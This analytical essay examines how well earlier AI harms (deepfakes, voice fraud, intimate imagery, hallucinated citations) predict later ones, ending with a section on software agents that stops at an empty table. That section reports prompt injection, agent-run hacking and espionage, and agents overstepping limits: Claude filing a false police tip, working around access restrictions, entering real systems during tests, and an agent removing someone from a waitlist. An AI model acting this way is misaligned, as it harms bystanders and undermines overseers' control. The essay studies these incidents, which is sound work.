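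The main category's name is a bigger problem. Raza counts a paper as public-figure research if it mainly uses certain face-manipulation benchmarks, but by Raza's descriptions, only two of the ten benchmarks clearly feature public figures or celebrities. Several use actors, and three consist of still images. A program trained to detect face swaps on videos of actors might also detect a face swap that targets a schoolgirl. The 71.0 per cent is therefore better evidence that researchers studied manipulated faces than that they studied political propaganda.

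Researchers do not know whether such a detector would work on other harms. Raza looked for papers that trained a detector on one of the face benchmarks and tested it on intimate imagery, live telephone audio or private messaging, and found none. Detectors also become substantially less accurate when moved from one face benchmark to another. This suggests, but does not prove, that solving the hardest case, high-quality video of famous people, will not automatically solve the others.

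The search may also have missed relevant work because of the journals and conferences it covered. Studies of intimate imagery often appear in research on security or on how people use computers, and Raza's keyword search returned few papers from either field. It is therefore safest to read the finding of one paper as describing mainstream machine learning.

### Problems with the harm data

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to give losses from AI-related scams, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes. It put them at $893 million for all kinds of AI. Raza's account of fraud goes beyond this evidence. According to Raza, the FBI has flagged complaints about synthetic media since 2022, the number has grown more than tenfold, and losses are in the billions. But no earlier count exists under the same label from which to calculate growth.

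Raza also uses the Arup theft to illustrate real-time fraud, although the police found that the video contained no interaction. For abuse imagery, Raza relies on the 260-fold rise in AI videos that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed, but the foundation's combined count of images and videos rose by only 14 per cent. These choices make the harm appear to have grown faster than the data can establish.

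The claim that the expected threat did not arrive is further weakened by the use of fake videos of public figures to advertise fraudulent investments. The FBI report, as ASIS quotes it, describes investment clubs that attract victims with AI-generated videos and voices of "celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures". Investment fraud is by far the largest source of AI-related losses, although the FBI does not report losses from fake videos and chatbots separately. Raza's categories are based partly on who appears in a fake, which is a poor guide to its purpose.

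None of this justifies the current balance of research. Even if the harm from intimate imagery has grown much more slowly than Raza says, one paper in 389 is very little for an abuse with so many known victims. The case for studying live calls is weaker, because the family-emergency calls the FBI could identify accounted for a small part of the losses and the most famous video call was a recording.

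### How an early threat lasted through benchmarks

The first deepfakes on Reddit were pornographic, so a forecaster who had looked at their purpose would have started with sexual abuse. Researchers focused on the technique instead. In 2019, FaceForensics++ gave them a collection of manipulated face videos and the simple task of labeling each one real or fake. Later benchmarks added more faces and newer generators but kept much the same task. Chesney and Citron's article illustrated the danger with public figures and gave researchers a reason to care about it.

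Raza attributes this persistence to researchers' incentives. A student who tests a detector on FaceForensics++ can compare it with dozens of others by a familiar measure, and reviewers know how to judge the result. To work on detecting scam calls, the student must first obtain recordings, design a test and persuade reviewers that the test is sensible. The FaceForensics++ project is more likely to produce a paper on time, regardless of which problem does more harm. Each new paper also adds another result to compare with, which makes the benchmark more attractive to the next student.

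Legal and ethical limits on collecting data add to the imbalance. Researchers can share videos of actors, but they cannot freely share intimate images of victims, and they cannot collect child sexual abuse material at all. Telephone companies and the police hold most recordings of scam calls. Publicity also contributes, because one fake video of a president can lead to hearings and new funding, while thousands of smaller cases get a line in an annual report.

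This explanation is plausible, but Raza did not test it, for instance by interviewing researchers or comparing their choices before and after a new benchmark appeared. Raza calls the missing benchmarks the "direct upstream cause" of the missing papers, but the legal restrictions could have caused both. If so, a new benchmark for intimate imagery would be very hard to build, and calling on researchers to change their priorities would achieve little. The explanation is more promising for scam calls, where willing volunteers could record realistic conversations. A rise in papers after the release of such recordings would be good evidence that benchmarks shape what researchers study.

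Raza also considers whether detection is the right defence. Some researchers would rather attach a cryptographic record of origin to genuine media. Raza replies that a parent cannot use such a record to check whether the voice on the telephone is their daughter's, which is true of ordinary calls today. Others say that the harms are social and need better policing, education and rules for platforms. Raza answers that AI has greatly increased the scale of these harms, since voice-clone scams did not exist at the current volume before voice-cloning tools. But such scams could hardly have existed without those tools, so the relevant comparison is with all impersonation fraud. Detectors were also not needed to expose two of the known thefts. An unfamiliar telephone number exposed the 2019 theft, and a check with head office exposed the Arup theft.

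### Has the election harm merely been delayed?

Raza thinks the strongest objection is that a disaster that did not happen in 2024 may happen in 2028. Raza accepts this but replies that a possible future harm does not justify neglecting a present one, and that additional research would do more good elsewhere.

The concession is clearly right. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the five elections that Raza lists, gives a 1 in 7 chance that a fake video will decide the next one, or 1 in 3 if the five count as a single observation. Both figures are surely much too high, because the rule assumes even odds before any election is observed, but they show how little one year of elections can rule out.

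Raza's reply is incomplete as a general rule, because a small chance of a very grave harm can justify more effort than a certain but lesser harm. It works here because the papers are so unevenly distributed. If researchers had devoted a tenth of the 276 public-figure papers to the three neglected categories, those categories would have had about 30 papers instead of 2, and public-figure video would still have had 64 per cent of the total. Researchers could make a change of that size and still take precautions about elections.

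### Did preparation prevent it?

The other objection is that preparation prevented the disaster. Raza gives three replies. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught most of the known fakes, and detection software generally confirmed their findings. The large platforms' reports for 2024 do not show that the platforms used deepfake detectors widely enough to protect several national elections. And nobody has produced a record of fakes that detectors suppressed and that would otherwise have caused a disaster.

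The second reply is the most convincing, since a detector that platforms barely used cannot have protected many voters. The first is weaker than it looks, because any fake that software blocked before people saw it would be missing from the list of known incidents, so the list will consist of fakes that people caught.

Deterrence rarely leaves the kind of evidence the third reply requires. A forger who expects exposure and gives up creates no file for anyone to suppress. Raza is right that people who credit detectors with preventing the disaster should provide evidence, but the lack of any record of suppressed files is not evidence that nobody was deterred.

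Preparation also involved much more than building detectors. Years of warnings may have made journalists quicker to question the Slovak recording and voters less likely to believe it. Raza's evidence that people caught the fakes is consistent with this. So Raza gives good reasons to doubt that detection research prevented a disaster, but much weaker reasons to doubt that preparation in general did.

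Restrictions by the companies that make generators are harder to assess. OpenAI's limits on depicting people in Sora cannot explain the outcome in 2024, because Sora reached the public only after the American election. ElevenLabs announced its restrictions in early 2023, well before the voting in Slovakia and New Hampshire. Those restrictions did not stop the Biden calls, and nobody knows how many impersonators they discouraged.

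## Why some harms carry over and others do not

Sexual imagery and fraud both spread from one kind of generator to another, but the fake video that researchers expected to decide an election has not appeared. People attempted all three with much the same tools, so better technology cannot explain the difference. Assessing premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that the causes of the pattern are present in the new modality, requires knowing what those causes were.

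### What 499 incidents have in common

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in 499 incidents from two public databases. They kept only cases in which generative AI was at fault. For each one, two researchers recorded the type of output, who was harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed.

| Output | Incidents | Share | Failure that stood out |
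|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 219 | 44% | Hallucination |
| Still image | 93 | 19% | Malicious use |
| Video | 76 | 15% | Malicious use |
| Audio | 49 | 10% | Malicious use |
| Multimodal | 62 | 12% | Malicious use |

Hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact, was prevalent in text, while malicious use was the most common failure in every other modality. The team recorded only 56 hallucinations in total, so they account for at most about a quarter of the text incidents, which makes the contrast less sharp. The contrast also arises partly because errors differ between modalities. A chatbot's error may be a false statement that somebody acts on, whereas an image generator's may be a hand with six fingers.

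Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. The largest category, with 178 occurrences, consisted mainly of impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. The victims were third parties in all but one case. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues conclude from this contrast and the differences between modalities that effective governance is "necessarily application-specific."

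Forecasters should compare specific applications, such as imitating a relative to obtain money, rather than whole modalities, such as audio and video. Even a single text generator needs different safeguards for different uses. A lawyer who asks it for precedents needs accurate answers and a warning that some may be false. The victim of a phishing email written with it never sees that warning, and needs the developer or the email provider to stop the message.

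The conclusion is sensible, but the study is fairly weak evidence for it. In the published version, Li and colleagues call their analysis "strictly correlative". They also assumed the worst when a report lacked detail. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the advice had been wrong. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) is a partial check on the results. In the 1,126 incidents it describes, false information, impersonation and fraud, and damage to reputation or dignity also dominate. But it puts disinformation and hallucination in one category, so it cannot confirm that malice and error belong to different modalities.

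### The same tactics in different modalities

The Google study by Marchal and colleagues covers 191 cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Nearly nine in ten exploited ordinary capabilities, such as producing a lifelike voice. Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations of attacks on AI systems, and the team found only two attacks on systems in real use. Developers therefore cannot prevent most misuse by fixing flaws, because it relies on capabilities that paying customers also want.

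The table shows how often the team linked some of the main tactics to each modality.

| Tactic | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 3 | 4 | 28 | 21 |
| Intimate imagery of adults | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Inventing online personas | 18 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Fabricating evidence | 12 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Producing or spreading material in bulk | 24 | 15 | 4 | 1 |

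Audio and video account for 49 of the 56 links for impersonation, and images and video account for 22 of the 24 for intimate imagery. A tactic seems to recur in modalities that can produce what the offender needs, and rarely elsewhere. A simple first test for any forecast of transfer is therefore whether the next modality can produce it. For example, voice cloning gave good reason to expect video impersonation but little reason to expect fake nudes.

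The same study also found that impersonation was used 22 times for fraud and 20 times to manipulate opinion. At least in the cases that reached the news, people tried political impersonation about as often as fraudulent impersonation, so the election forecast failed because too few attempts succeeded, not because too few were made.

In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) studied 35 incidents involving speech generators from 2019 to 2023, and classified each by how the AI affected the victim and whether the person responsible intended harm. They explain how AI can harm people who never encounter it, through someone else's reaction to its output. In "swatting", for example, a caller uses a synthetic voice to report a bomb or a violent crime, and the police believe the call and enter the home of a family who never heard the voice.

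Hutiri and colleagues propose extending their scheme to images and video by replacing a victim's "own voice" with their "face and body image" as the thing an offender takes. This works well for intimate imagery, but a forecaster who relied on the voice record would have missed tools built to harm people. The researchers found no speech generator created for that purpose, whereas DeepNude made only fake nudes. They also acknowledge that a harm must occur before their method can trace how it arose. The scheme therefore organises precedents well but doesn't predict which ones will recur.

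### Six candidate conditions

The case histories suggest six conditions that might cause a harm to carry over to the next modality. The table applies them to the two harms that carried over and the one that did not.

| Condition | Intimate imagery | Voice fraud | Video that decides an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already want to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It takes little skill | Yes, with undressing apps | Yes | Yes, for a simple fake |
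| A channel already exists | Group chats, social networks | Telephone | Social networks, television |
| Data on the victim are easy to get | A photograph | A short recording | Hours of footage |
| Tools are beyond the developer's control | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The target cannot easily check | Checking does not help | Yes | Usually no |

Existing demand is probably close to necessary for a harm to carry over, since Marchal and colleagues note that impersonation scams, forgery and invented personas all predate generative AI. But propagandists wanted fake videos as much as fraudsters wanted fake voices, so demand cannot explain why only one of the two forecasts failed.

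A harm can carry over even when committing it takes some skill, since face-swapping spread before undressing apps made the abuse easy. Easier tools mainly changed who took part, as the teenagers in the South Korean cases show. A forecaster should therefore use the skill required to predict who will offend and how much harm will occur, rather than whether any harm will occur.

All three cases had an available channel and data on the victim. The failed forecast had the best supply of data, because politicians regularly speak on camera. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) used 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 direct reports from Americans and 2,221 Reddit discussions to develop a taxonomy of voice risks that considers legal protection as well as public exposure. They argue that attackers have reason to choose people who are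 useful to imitate but poorly placed to resist. A little-known voice actor may have as many recordings online as a film star but, unlike the star, no lawyer.

The evidence on tools that developers cannot control is mixed. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the model behind an undressing tool, it was an openly available one such as Stable Diffusion. But people have also used Grok to undress women in images and ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden's voice, and both are hosted systems. Harm can evidently transfer while the developer still controls the tool. Losing that control matters more afterwards, when the developer wants to stop the harm.

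### Harms that survive disbelief

Only the condition in the last row separates the failed forecast from the other two, and it needs rewording. An employee alone on the telephone with a supposed boss cannot easily check who is calling, but journalists, opponents and fact-checkers will scrutinize a video of a presidential candidate. Intimate imagery doesn't fit this contrast, because the victim already knows the picture is fake. Li and colleagues cite Ding and Suresh's argument that being detectable by software does not make such imagery harmless. A better condition is that the harm occurs even if most people who see or hear the fake do not believe it.

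Intimate imagery clearly meets this condition, and fraud meets it because a fraudster can ignore everyone who hangs up. Election interference usually does not, because it requires persuading many people and keeping them persuaded until they vote.

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people see a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, and only 100 believe it. If each of them loses $5,000, the fraudster makes $500,000. A fake video of a candidate that changed 100 votes would almost never change the result of a national election. Fake celebrity advertisements can do harm even though they are quite easy to check, so the condition must include the number of people a fake has to deceive.

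This fits with an argument by Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Li and colleagues also cite. They think misinformation is limited by distribution rather than creation, so making fakes cheaper to produce should have little effect. Li and colleagues reply that some fakes have done serious harm, such as an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused the American stock market to dip. This is a good example, but it also suggests why elections are different. Traders may sell within minutes, before anyone has checked a picture, while voters usually have days. The condition therefore implies that the most dangerous election fakes are those released too late to rebut, like the Slovak recording that came out during the media silence.

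This condition could easily fit the results by luck, because there are six candidates and only three harms. Suppose none of the six had anything to do with transfer, and a coin toss decided whether each one held for each harm. Each condition would then have a 1 in 8 chance of holding for the two harms that transferred and failing for the one that did not. The chance that at least one of the six would fit this pattern is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55 per cent. Rewording a condition after seeing the results makes a lucky match more likely.

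Harms that were not used to choose the condition are a better test of it. Phishing emails and romance scams need to fool only a few people, and criminals have readily used text generators for both. Batches of propaganda comments need a large audience and have usually failed to find one. Swatting needs to convince only one police dispatcher, and Hutiri and colleagues describe a growing number of such attacks. All of these cases fit the condition, but their outcomes were already known, so none is a true forecast. The condition will deserve more confidence if it correctly predicts which harms transfer to a modality that people have barely begun to misuse.

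### Succession and common cause

Sexual abuse appeared in face-swap video, then in still images, then in fully generated video. This sequence could arise because abuse in one modality leads to abuse in the next, or because abuse in all three has a common cause. In the second case, people who already wanted such material took up each tool as it became available, and would have taken up generated video even if undressing apps had never existed.

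Harm in one modality can predict harm in the next when both have a common cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. But a safeguard on the first modality won't prevent harm in the second that would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 people make abusive videos, and 900 of them would have done so without ever using an image generator. Even a perfect safeguard on image generators would have prevented at most 100 of them from making videos. Under pure succession, where all 1,000 made videos only because they had first used an image generator, the safeguard could have prevented all of them from doing so.

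Most of the evidence favours a common cause. Most of the British helpline's callers who had viewed AI abuse images had also viewed ordinary ones, and AI videos were closer in severity to ordinary abuse videos than to AI stills, as we would expect if the offenders' tastes predated the AI material. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that malicious use rose sharply from the early 2020s and accelerated from 2023 to 2025. It links this rise to the growing visibility of deepfake sexual abuse material, grooming and impersonation. The simultaneous rise of several kinds of abuse suggests a shared cause, such as cheap tools, although greater press attention could produce the same pattern.

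Harm in one modality has also contributed to harm in the next, mostly through know-how and business. Undressing apps that started with photographs later added video, which gave their operators a new product to sell to existing customers. Closing such a business early might have slowed the spread of undressing videos even if it changed nobody's desires. The same motive therefore seems to drive the harm in each modality, and some of the means carry over from one to the next.

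When the same motive lies behind three successful transfers, they count as less than three independent observations, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of another transfer nearer 2/3 than 4/5. Because the motive is shared, forecasters should also study how people commit the offence without AI. For example, ordinary business email fraud may predict fraud with a new tool better than fraud with the previous generator does.

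### Products that combine modalities

The idea of transfer assumes that modalities can be told apart, which is becoming harder. Hutiri and colleagues describe videos on a viral social media channel in which copies of dead children recounted their own murders. The makers needed a speech generator for the voices and a video tool for the faces. An analyst could classify this as a voice harm that spread to video, a video harm that spread to voice, or a single harm that needed both.

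The choice affects the statistics. Li and colleagues put 62 incidents in a separate multimodal category. The total for still images is 93, which video would overtake if all 62 involved video (rising from 76 to 138), as would audio if they all involved audio (rising from 49 to 111). The study therefore cannot establish which modality comes second to text, even before allowing for reporting bias.

Rules written for one modality can also leave gaps in others. Sharma and colleagues list a US state-level AI framework that bans the sexual impersonation of children in text but not in voice. Someone who drafted such a rule based on the record of chatbot harms might well have considered only text. For a product that writes, speaks and draws, a forecaster would do better to list what an offender could do with the whole product than to consult a separate precedent for each type of output.

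### Harms with no ancestor among media generators

Some harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and invented court citations, could not have been forecast from earlier image, voice or video generators. Neither is misuse in the strict sense, because nobody has to intend harm, and both begin with the user rather than an offender who targets someone else. The six conditions assume an offender, so they would not have identified either harm.

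Dependence comes from conversation sustained over months, which a picture or a recording cannot provide. When Hutiri and colleagues compared their voice incidents with an existing taxonomy of chatbot harms, they had to add a category for people who "become reliant on" AI. Incident databases are poor at detecting this harm. Li and colleagues found one case of addiction and one of over-reliance among their 499 incidents, and they warn that databases of single events miss harms that build up gradually.

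*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The association was small. Initial use one standard deviation more intense than average predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey. That survey also measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same point, so loneliness may have led to the chatbot use instead of resulting from it.

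Researchers can avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is good evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, but weaker evidence about lonely people who seek one out and use it for a year. The paper also describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five used manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt, when people tried to say goodbye, and these messages significantly increased engagement. Some of the dependence may therefore result from design choices that a developer could change before release.

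*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found emotional dependence together with harm to the user's relationship with the chatbot 25 times, the third most frequent of the factors studied. One participant was sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. The counts show which problems occur together, but how many users are affected remains unclear.

A forecaster could have found a precedent for dependence outside generative AI, in games and apps that people find hard to put down. The trial's use of word games as its comparison reflects this. Habit-forming products would have been a much more useful reference class here than media generators, whose best-known victims were third parties.

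Invented citations have a different origin. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI. Most of it came from people representing themselves, but more than 800 of the decisions involved lawyers. Li and colleagues point out that the system has to invent a case and the user has to fail to check it. A forecaster who knew that text generators make things up could have predicted false citations in general terms, but the record of deepfakes would not have helped.

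The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that it held an estimated 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 in November 2026, though the quarterly count was falling.

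| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to late November | 117 |

At the rate so far, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which fits the expectation that a record of errors becomes outdated faster than a record of misuse. However, some of the decline may disappear as more cases are found. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently found many of these late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Charlotin also notes that the database includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

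Less obvious errors may be replacing the invented cases. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but noticing a missing argument takes a lawyer who knows the client's case. These less obvious errors are much less likely than invented cases to appear in a judge's decision, and therefore in the database.

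## Software agents: when the output is an action

A text generator can write a letter, but an agent can also send it. This makes agents a harder test of whether earlier harms predict later ones than another media generator would be, and by late 2026 there had been enough incidents to attempt that test. Criminals and spies have used agents for much the same purposes as they used text generators. But agents have also done things no user wanted, such as filing a false police tip, entering other people's computers and removing a stranger from a waiting list. The record of misuse gave no reason to expect these actions.

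### From a request to an action

Most agents are built around a model that generates text. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday. A program sends the model the request, a list of possible actions and a picture of the screen. The model generates a line of text that stands for an action, such as clicking on the search box. The program performs the click and sends the model a new picture of the screen, and the model generates the next action. This continues until the model generates a message that the task is finished or a question for the user.

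Operator, which OpenAI released to a limited group of users in January 2025, worked this way in a web browser. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI first taught the model to read a screen and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach the model to reason, correct its errors and adapt to unexpected events. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had opened a similar feature to public testing three months earlier, according to its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

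The user of a software agent sets the goal, but the model chooses most of the steps. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look through some code for the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. Willison returned to the computer a few minutes later to find the agent opening browser windows, which Willison had not asked it to do. This was harmless, but Willison could not have listed the agent's actions beforehand, and a developer who wants to restrict an agent has the same difficulty.

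### What changes when a system can act

With a chatbot, a person carries out the last step and may notice a problem first. An agent acts without that check unless its developer adds it back. Agents are also harder to filter. A filter can recognise a fake nude from the picture alone, but a command to copy a folder looks the same whether the folder belongs to the user or to a hospital that the user has broken into.

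An agent also holds permissions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a later product that combined Operator's browser with a tool for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. Anyone who gains control of such an agent may be able to reach whatever its owner has connected to it. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that let AI systems connect to tools through one common standard.

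Errors compound because each step starts from the result of the last. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps correctly (0.99⁵⁰). An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step has about the same chance of completing 500 steps, so better models won't make failures rarer if people give them correspondingly longer tasks. Real agents correct some mistakes, but OpenAI found that Operator's mistakes in editing text sometimes led to more mistakes until it ran out of time.

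Outsiders can also influence an agent through prompt injection. They plant instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one input, and has no fully reliable way to tell which part has authority. Willison (2026) considers an AI system especially vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these would protect the data, but an assistant that handles email needs all three.

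OpenAI divided Operator's hazards by source: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a website that tries to trick the model. Earlier misuse of generators is a precedent mainly for the first.

### Spam, fraud and harassment

In January 2025, a forecaster who knew how people had misused text, voice and image generators would have expected them to use agents for spam, fraud, harassment and help with hacking. OpenAI's rules for its Operator agent prohibited spam, fraud, impersonation and bullying. When the company offered the underlying model to developers that March, it warned of "automated spam or fraud at greater volume".

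All of these have occurred in some form, but the evidence about agents is uneven. The New York Times found groups in three countries using agents to run thousands of fake accounts. An agent saves a propagandist more labour than a text generator does because it also posts the messages and manages the accounts, but it doesn't supply an audience, which most of the text campaigns lacked.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. But a fraudster can use Claude to write an app or a flirtatious message without using it as an agent, so the case is only weak evidence that agents have changed fraud. Anthropic also describes a French-speaking activist who built a platform for doxxing (publishing people's private information to expose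 them to harassment). Harms seen in earlier modalities correctly predicted these types of harm, but nobody has counted cases well enough to say whether agents have made them more common.

### Extortion and espionage

Hacking is much better documented. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. In November, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the spies used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scouting networks to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The spies targeted about 30 organisations, including government agencies, large technology companies,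 banks and chemical manufacturers, but Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that they breached only a small number.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the work, not a measure of the campaign's success. That share matters because skilled labour limits how many networks a group can attack. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can attempt five to ten times as many intrusions, provided that the remaining work doesn't become a bottleneck. Text generators saved propagandists much less, because writing was only one of their costs.

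Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several more groups. In most of these operations, agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

| Group | Targets | Agents' part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Most stages, from finding targets to sorting stolen data | Mainly refining the agents' instructions |
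| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Many companies, including a software provider with about 200 affected customers | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Setting general goals |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Continuous scouting and research into software flaws | Hands-on intrusions, with AI assistance |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Scouting and attacks in parallel | Defining the targets |
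| French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Scouting and reviewing code for weaknesses | Directing the campaign |

The suspected Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The extortionists stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it to pressure the company. In another attack, they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some of which contained people's political opinions.

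Anyone relying on precedent would have correctly predicted that criminals and state-backed groups would use agents for hacking. Hacking also meets the condition that a harm can succeed without fooling many people, since one working password may be enough. Precedent was a poor guide to how the work would be divided between people and AI. The criminals in OpenAI's October 2025 report had probably assembled ChatGPT's pieces of code themselves, but a month later Anthropic described a campaign in which the AI system did most of the assembling too. An agent can do a great deal of damage without novel abilities by performing familiar tasks quickly.

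The later cases went beyond speeding up known attacks, so a forecast limited to that would have been wrong by the spring of 2026. Anthropic reports that the Chinese-speaking group's research found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory, and that the French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented weakness in website software.

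It is harder to estimate how much of the harm AI caused. Anthropic assesses "uplift", the speed, scale and depth that attackers gain from AI, but nobody can observe the same gang working without it. ShinyHunters was already known for several large thefts followed by demands for payment. Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for a lone activist, but it is the company's judgement rather than a measurement.

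Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical. Its broader study covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3 per cent of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concludes that how misusers coordinate AI now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk ones better than their technical skill does. But the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how common high-risk or low-risk misusers are.

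### Harm without a malicious user

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude falsely claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a culprit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

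The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after Claude had submitted it, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A list of banned actions is limited by how well its author can foresee what the agent will try.

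Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of unintended action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

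Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

An agent outside Anthropic's tests did something similar. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an Australian user asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Claude, to book a place in a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the rules allowed. It then removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do. The harm was trivial, but the same behaviour could be serious on a waiting list for hospital appointments.

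The more serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In all four, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet.

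The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. This is strong evidence that the problem can recur. However, the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's generally released models, and all the runs involved one kind of task, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the problem.

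Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no cases of similar or greater severity beyond the four it already knew about. The low rate of 4 in 481 million is almost meaningless because most of those transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to enter a stranger's computer. As with deepfakes, the useful denominator is exposure, here the number of times a model met an obstacle and had a harmful way around it.

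Other companies have had similar problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenAI confirmed that a large group of its agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board.

These incidents are not misuse, because nobody intended the harm. Studying every fake nude, cloned voice and propaganda post would not have taught a forecaster that an agent might treat a rule as an obstacle. The incidents also weaken the expectation that a record of errors soon becomes outdated. Better models invent fewer court cases, but a more capable agent may find more ways around a restriction. The evidence on this is mixed, since Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models but the false tip came from Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older one.

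### How well OpenAI's document predicted the incidents

OpenAI published its account of Operator's hazards on the day it released the product, so hindsight could not have influenced the original text. The table compares this account, and the warning OpenAI added in March 2025, with later events involving any company's agents.

| What OpenAI wrote | Later events | Mark |
|---|---|---|
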